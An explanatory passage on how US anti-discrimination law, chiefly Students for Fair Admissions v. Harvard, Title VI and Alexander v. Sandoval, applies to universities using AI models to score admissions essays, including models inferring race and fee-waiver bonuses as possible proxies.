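The central ruling for American universities is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* from June 2023, in which the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had violated the law by considering applicants' race. The ruling binds public universities under the Constitution and, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, private ones that accept federal money. A university therefore can't tell a model to give points for race or adjust the model's scores to reach a racial balance.

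The Court still allows applicants to describe in essays how race has affected their lives. A university may give credit for the courage or determination this shows, as long as it treats the applicant as an individual, but the Court barred universities from using essays to bring back the racial preferences it prohibited.

A human reader can try to follow this distinction, but it is hard to tell whether a model's high score rewards determination or the race that the essay reveals. Deleting names and explicit mentions of race does not rule out the second, since Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race from teaching applications after removing such details. The Court did not consider software that infers an applicant's background without being asked. It is unclear whether a university would be liable for a preference it neither wanted nor knew about, or whether ignoring a test that revealed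 such a preference would count as intent.

A college could test for such a preference with pairs of essays that describe the same obstacle and the same response but signal different races. If the scores differ consistently, they depend on more than the applicant's determination.

Some models in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment gave generous credit for low income or first-generation status. Such credit is easier to defend legally than credit for race because it is not a racial classification. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's admissions policy that considered, among other things, whether applicants qualified for free or reduced-price school meals, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. But the Justice Department warned in July 2025 that it regards neutral criteria as unlawful if an institution chooses them as a proxy for race. The same fee-waiver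 bonus could therefore be lawful at a college that wants to help poor students and open to challenge at one where staff discuss its effect on racial balance in internal emails.

Applicants who suspect an unintentional disparity have less recourse in admissions than in hiring. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. A low impact ratio alone would not give a rejected student a case under Title VI, although a rejected job applicant could use the same figure as evidence under Title VII.
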